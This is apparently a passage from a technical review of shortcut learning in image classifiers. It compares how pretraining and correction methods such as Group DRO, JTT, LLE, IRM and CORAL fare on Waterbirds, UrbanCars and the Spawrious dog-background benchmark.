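Most digit experiments train a small network from random weights, whereas most photograph experiments fine-tune a large one already trained on millions of images. Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images, too few for a network to learn much about birds from scratch. *ModelDiff* (2022) reports an average accuracy on this dataset of 89.1% with pretraining and 63.9% without it.

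Pretraining also changes which shortcuts a network uses. The pretrained networks relied less on yellow as a sign of a landbird, but they had learned to associate landbirds with human faces. Adding a face to the background raised their predicted probability of "landbird" by up to 4% but had no significant effect on networks trained from scratch.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) compares random starting weights with four kinds of ImageNet pretraining, using a ResNet-50 throughout. Random starting weights were not competitive on Waterbirds or on satellite images, but the gap with pretraining was much smaller on CelebA, which has over 160,000 training images. The amount of training data may explain the difference, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

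Pretraining could affect the ranking of correction methods as well as their accuracy. If a network already has good features for birds, a method can succeed just by changing how much the last layer uses them. This would explain why methods that adjust only the final classification step ranked higher on Waterbirds than on Coloured MNIST, but the dataset and the network both differed in that comparison. A cleaner test would be to pretrain a network on plain digits, apply each method to coloured ones, and check whether the ranking changes.

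Larger pretraining datasets do not remove the problem. Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, with only its last layer retrained on ImageNet. Its accuracy dropped by 19.8 points on drawings and other renditions, compared with 50.4 for the same design trained on ImageNet alone. But changed backgrounds lowered its accuracy by 10.4 points, compared with 5.4 for the ImageNet-only network. Versions of CLIP were 12 to 16 points better at recognising cartons when the picture had a watermark. Their training data from the web also contains cartons with watermarks.

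### Several shortcuts at once

Coloured MNIST and Biased MNIST have one planted cue, so they cannot show whether removing one shortcut strengthens another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues built UrbanCars to test this on more realistic pictures. The network classifies each car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Each car is pasted onto a background beside another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each independently match the car's type in 95% of training images, so both conflict with it in only 0.25%.

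The table shows how far accuracy drops, compared with data like the training set, when one or both cues conflict with the label. LLE is the paper's own method.

| Method | Background conflicts | Object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 15.3 points | 11.2 points | 69.2 points |
| JTT, first network trained for 1 epoch | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| JTT, first network trained for 2 epochs | 23.3 | 5.3 | 52.1 |
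| Group DRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| LLE | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With labels for one cue, Group DRO greatly reduces or nearly removes that cue's effect but more than doubles the effect of the other. The two JTT rows show that its results depend heavily on how long the ordinary network trains before its mistakes are collected. After one epoch, that network's predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%, so its mistakes were mainly on images with conflicting backgrounds. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%, and JTT then reduced reliance on the object but increased reliance on the background.

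Only the cue labels change between the Group DRO rows, which is strong evidence that one shortcut can replace another. The same effect appears in Multi-Color MNIST, so the limitation comes from having a single cue rather than from using digits. The cues in UrbanCars also occupy their own pixels, much like a patch on a digit, so existing methods can perform poorly even when cues are easy to separate.

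The evidence from ordinary photographs is less clear. Restyling ImageNet's training images weakened the texture shortcut, but adding a watermark to carton images then raised accuracy on them by 36 points instead of 30. ImageNet has only 50 validation images of cartons, so the difference is three images. Many of the other increases that Li, Evtimov and colleagues count as one shortcut replacing another are below 10%.

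LLE trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, plus a classifier that sets the weight given to each layer. This requires knowing in advance which types of shortcut to expect. Despite its good results, LLE therefore does not solve the problem of unknown shortcuts, which researchers try to study by testing colour-blind methods on digit tasks.

Joshi and colleagues found that more groups also made the task harder, though they acknowledge that the datasets differ in other ways. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy, averaged over methods, was at most 5 points on datasets with 4 groups, nearly 10 with 8 groups and 18 with 16. Some digit tasks do have many groups. Biased MNIST, with ten digits and ten colours, has 100.

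### Spawrious, between digits and photographs

Lynch and colleagues tried to make realistic images while keeping the control that a digit task gives its designer. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 152,064 pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, and a captioning model to discard pictures without a recognisable dog. The classes are balanced, and the designer chooses which breeds appear in which settings.

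In the one-to-one version, each breed has its own background in 97% of images in one training environment and 87% in the other. The remaining images share a single background. In the hardest one-to-one task, for example, bulldogs appear in the jungle or on a beach during training. At test, they appear on mountains, where dachshunds appeared in the training images.

In the many-to-many version, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds and the other two breeds share a different pair. At test, the two groups of breeds swap backgrounds. In training, the background therefore narrows the choice to two breeds, as the digit does in Du's four-class task. A model that applies the same pattern at test will always rule out the correct breed.

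The table gives test accuracy averaged over the easy, medium and hard levels of each version. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. CausIRL and MMD-AAE, like CORAL, penalise differences between the feature distributions of the environments.

| Method | One-to-one, ResNet-18 | One-to-one, ResNet-50 | Many-to-many, ResNet-18 | Many-to-many, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.2% | 75.1% | 57.0% | 65.2% |
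| IRM | 67.7% | 75.6% | 53.4% | 68.3% |
| Group DRO | 67.2% | 77.8% | 59.9% | 67.3% |
| CORAL | 76.7% | 83.5% | 64.8% | 71.5% |
| CausIRL | 76.3% | 82.8% | 64.8% | 72.6% |
| MMD-AAE | 76.5% | 75.6% | 67.3% | 64.8% |

All the methods scored 98% to 99% on new images like the training ones, so the shortfall comes from the change of background. The failures are milder than on Coloured MNIST.

IRM does no better than ordinary training on the one-to-one tasks, even though their environments differ in a single number, as in Coloured MNIST. Changing that number from 97% to 87% affects only how often each background appears. A jungle background indicates a bulldog in both environments, and the shared background is equally likely to go with any breed. The background therefore passes IRM's test as a stable cue, much like the colours in the experiment by Galstyan and colleagues. Lynch and colleagues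 had expected methods such as IRM to detect from the change that the background is unreliable.

CORAL compares how common different features are, so it can detect that the shared background is more frequent in one environment. This may explain its lead of about 8 points over ordinary training. On Coloured MNIST, red and green are equally common in both environments, so comparing their frequencies does not help tell the environments apart. Different methods can therefore do best on two tasks even if the environments in each task differ in just one number.

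The size of the network also affects the ranking of methods. Averaged over all six tasks, MMD-AAE comes first with ResNet-18. With ResNet-50, it is almost level with ordinary training, which comes last. The images, breeds and backgrounds are the same in both cases, so even a ranking from realistic pictures may not hold for a different network.
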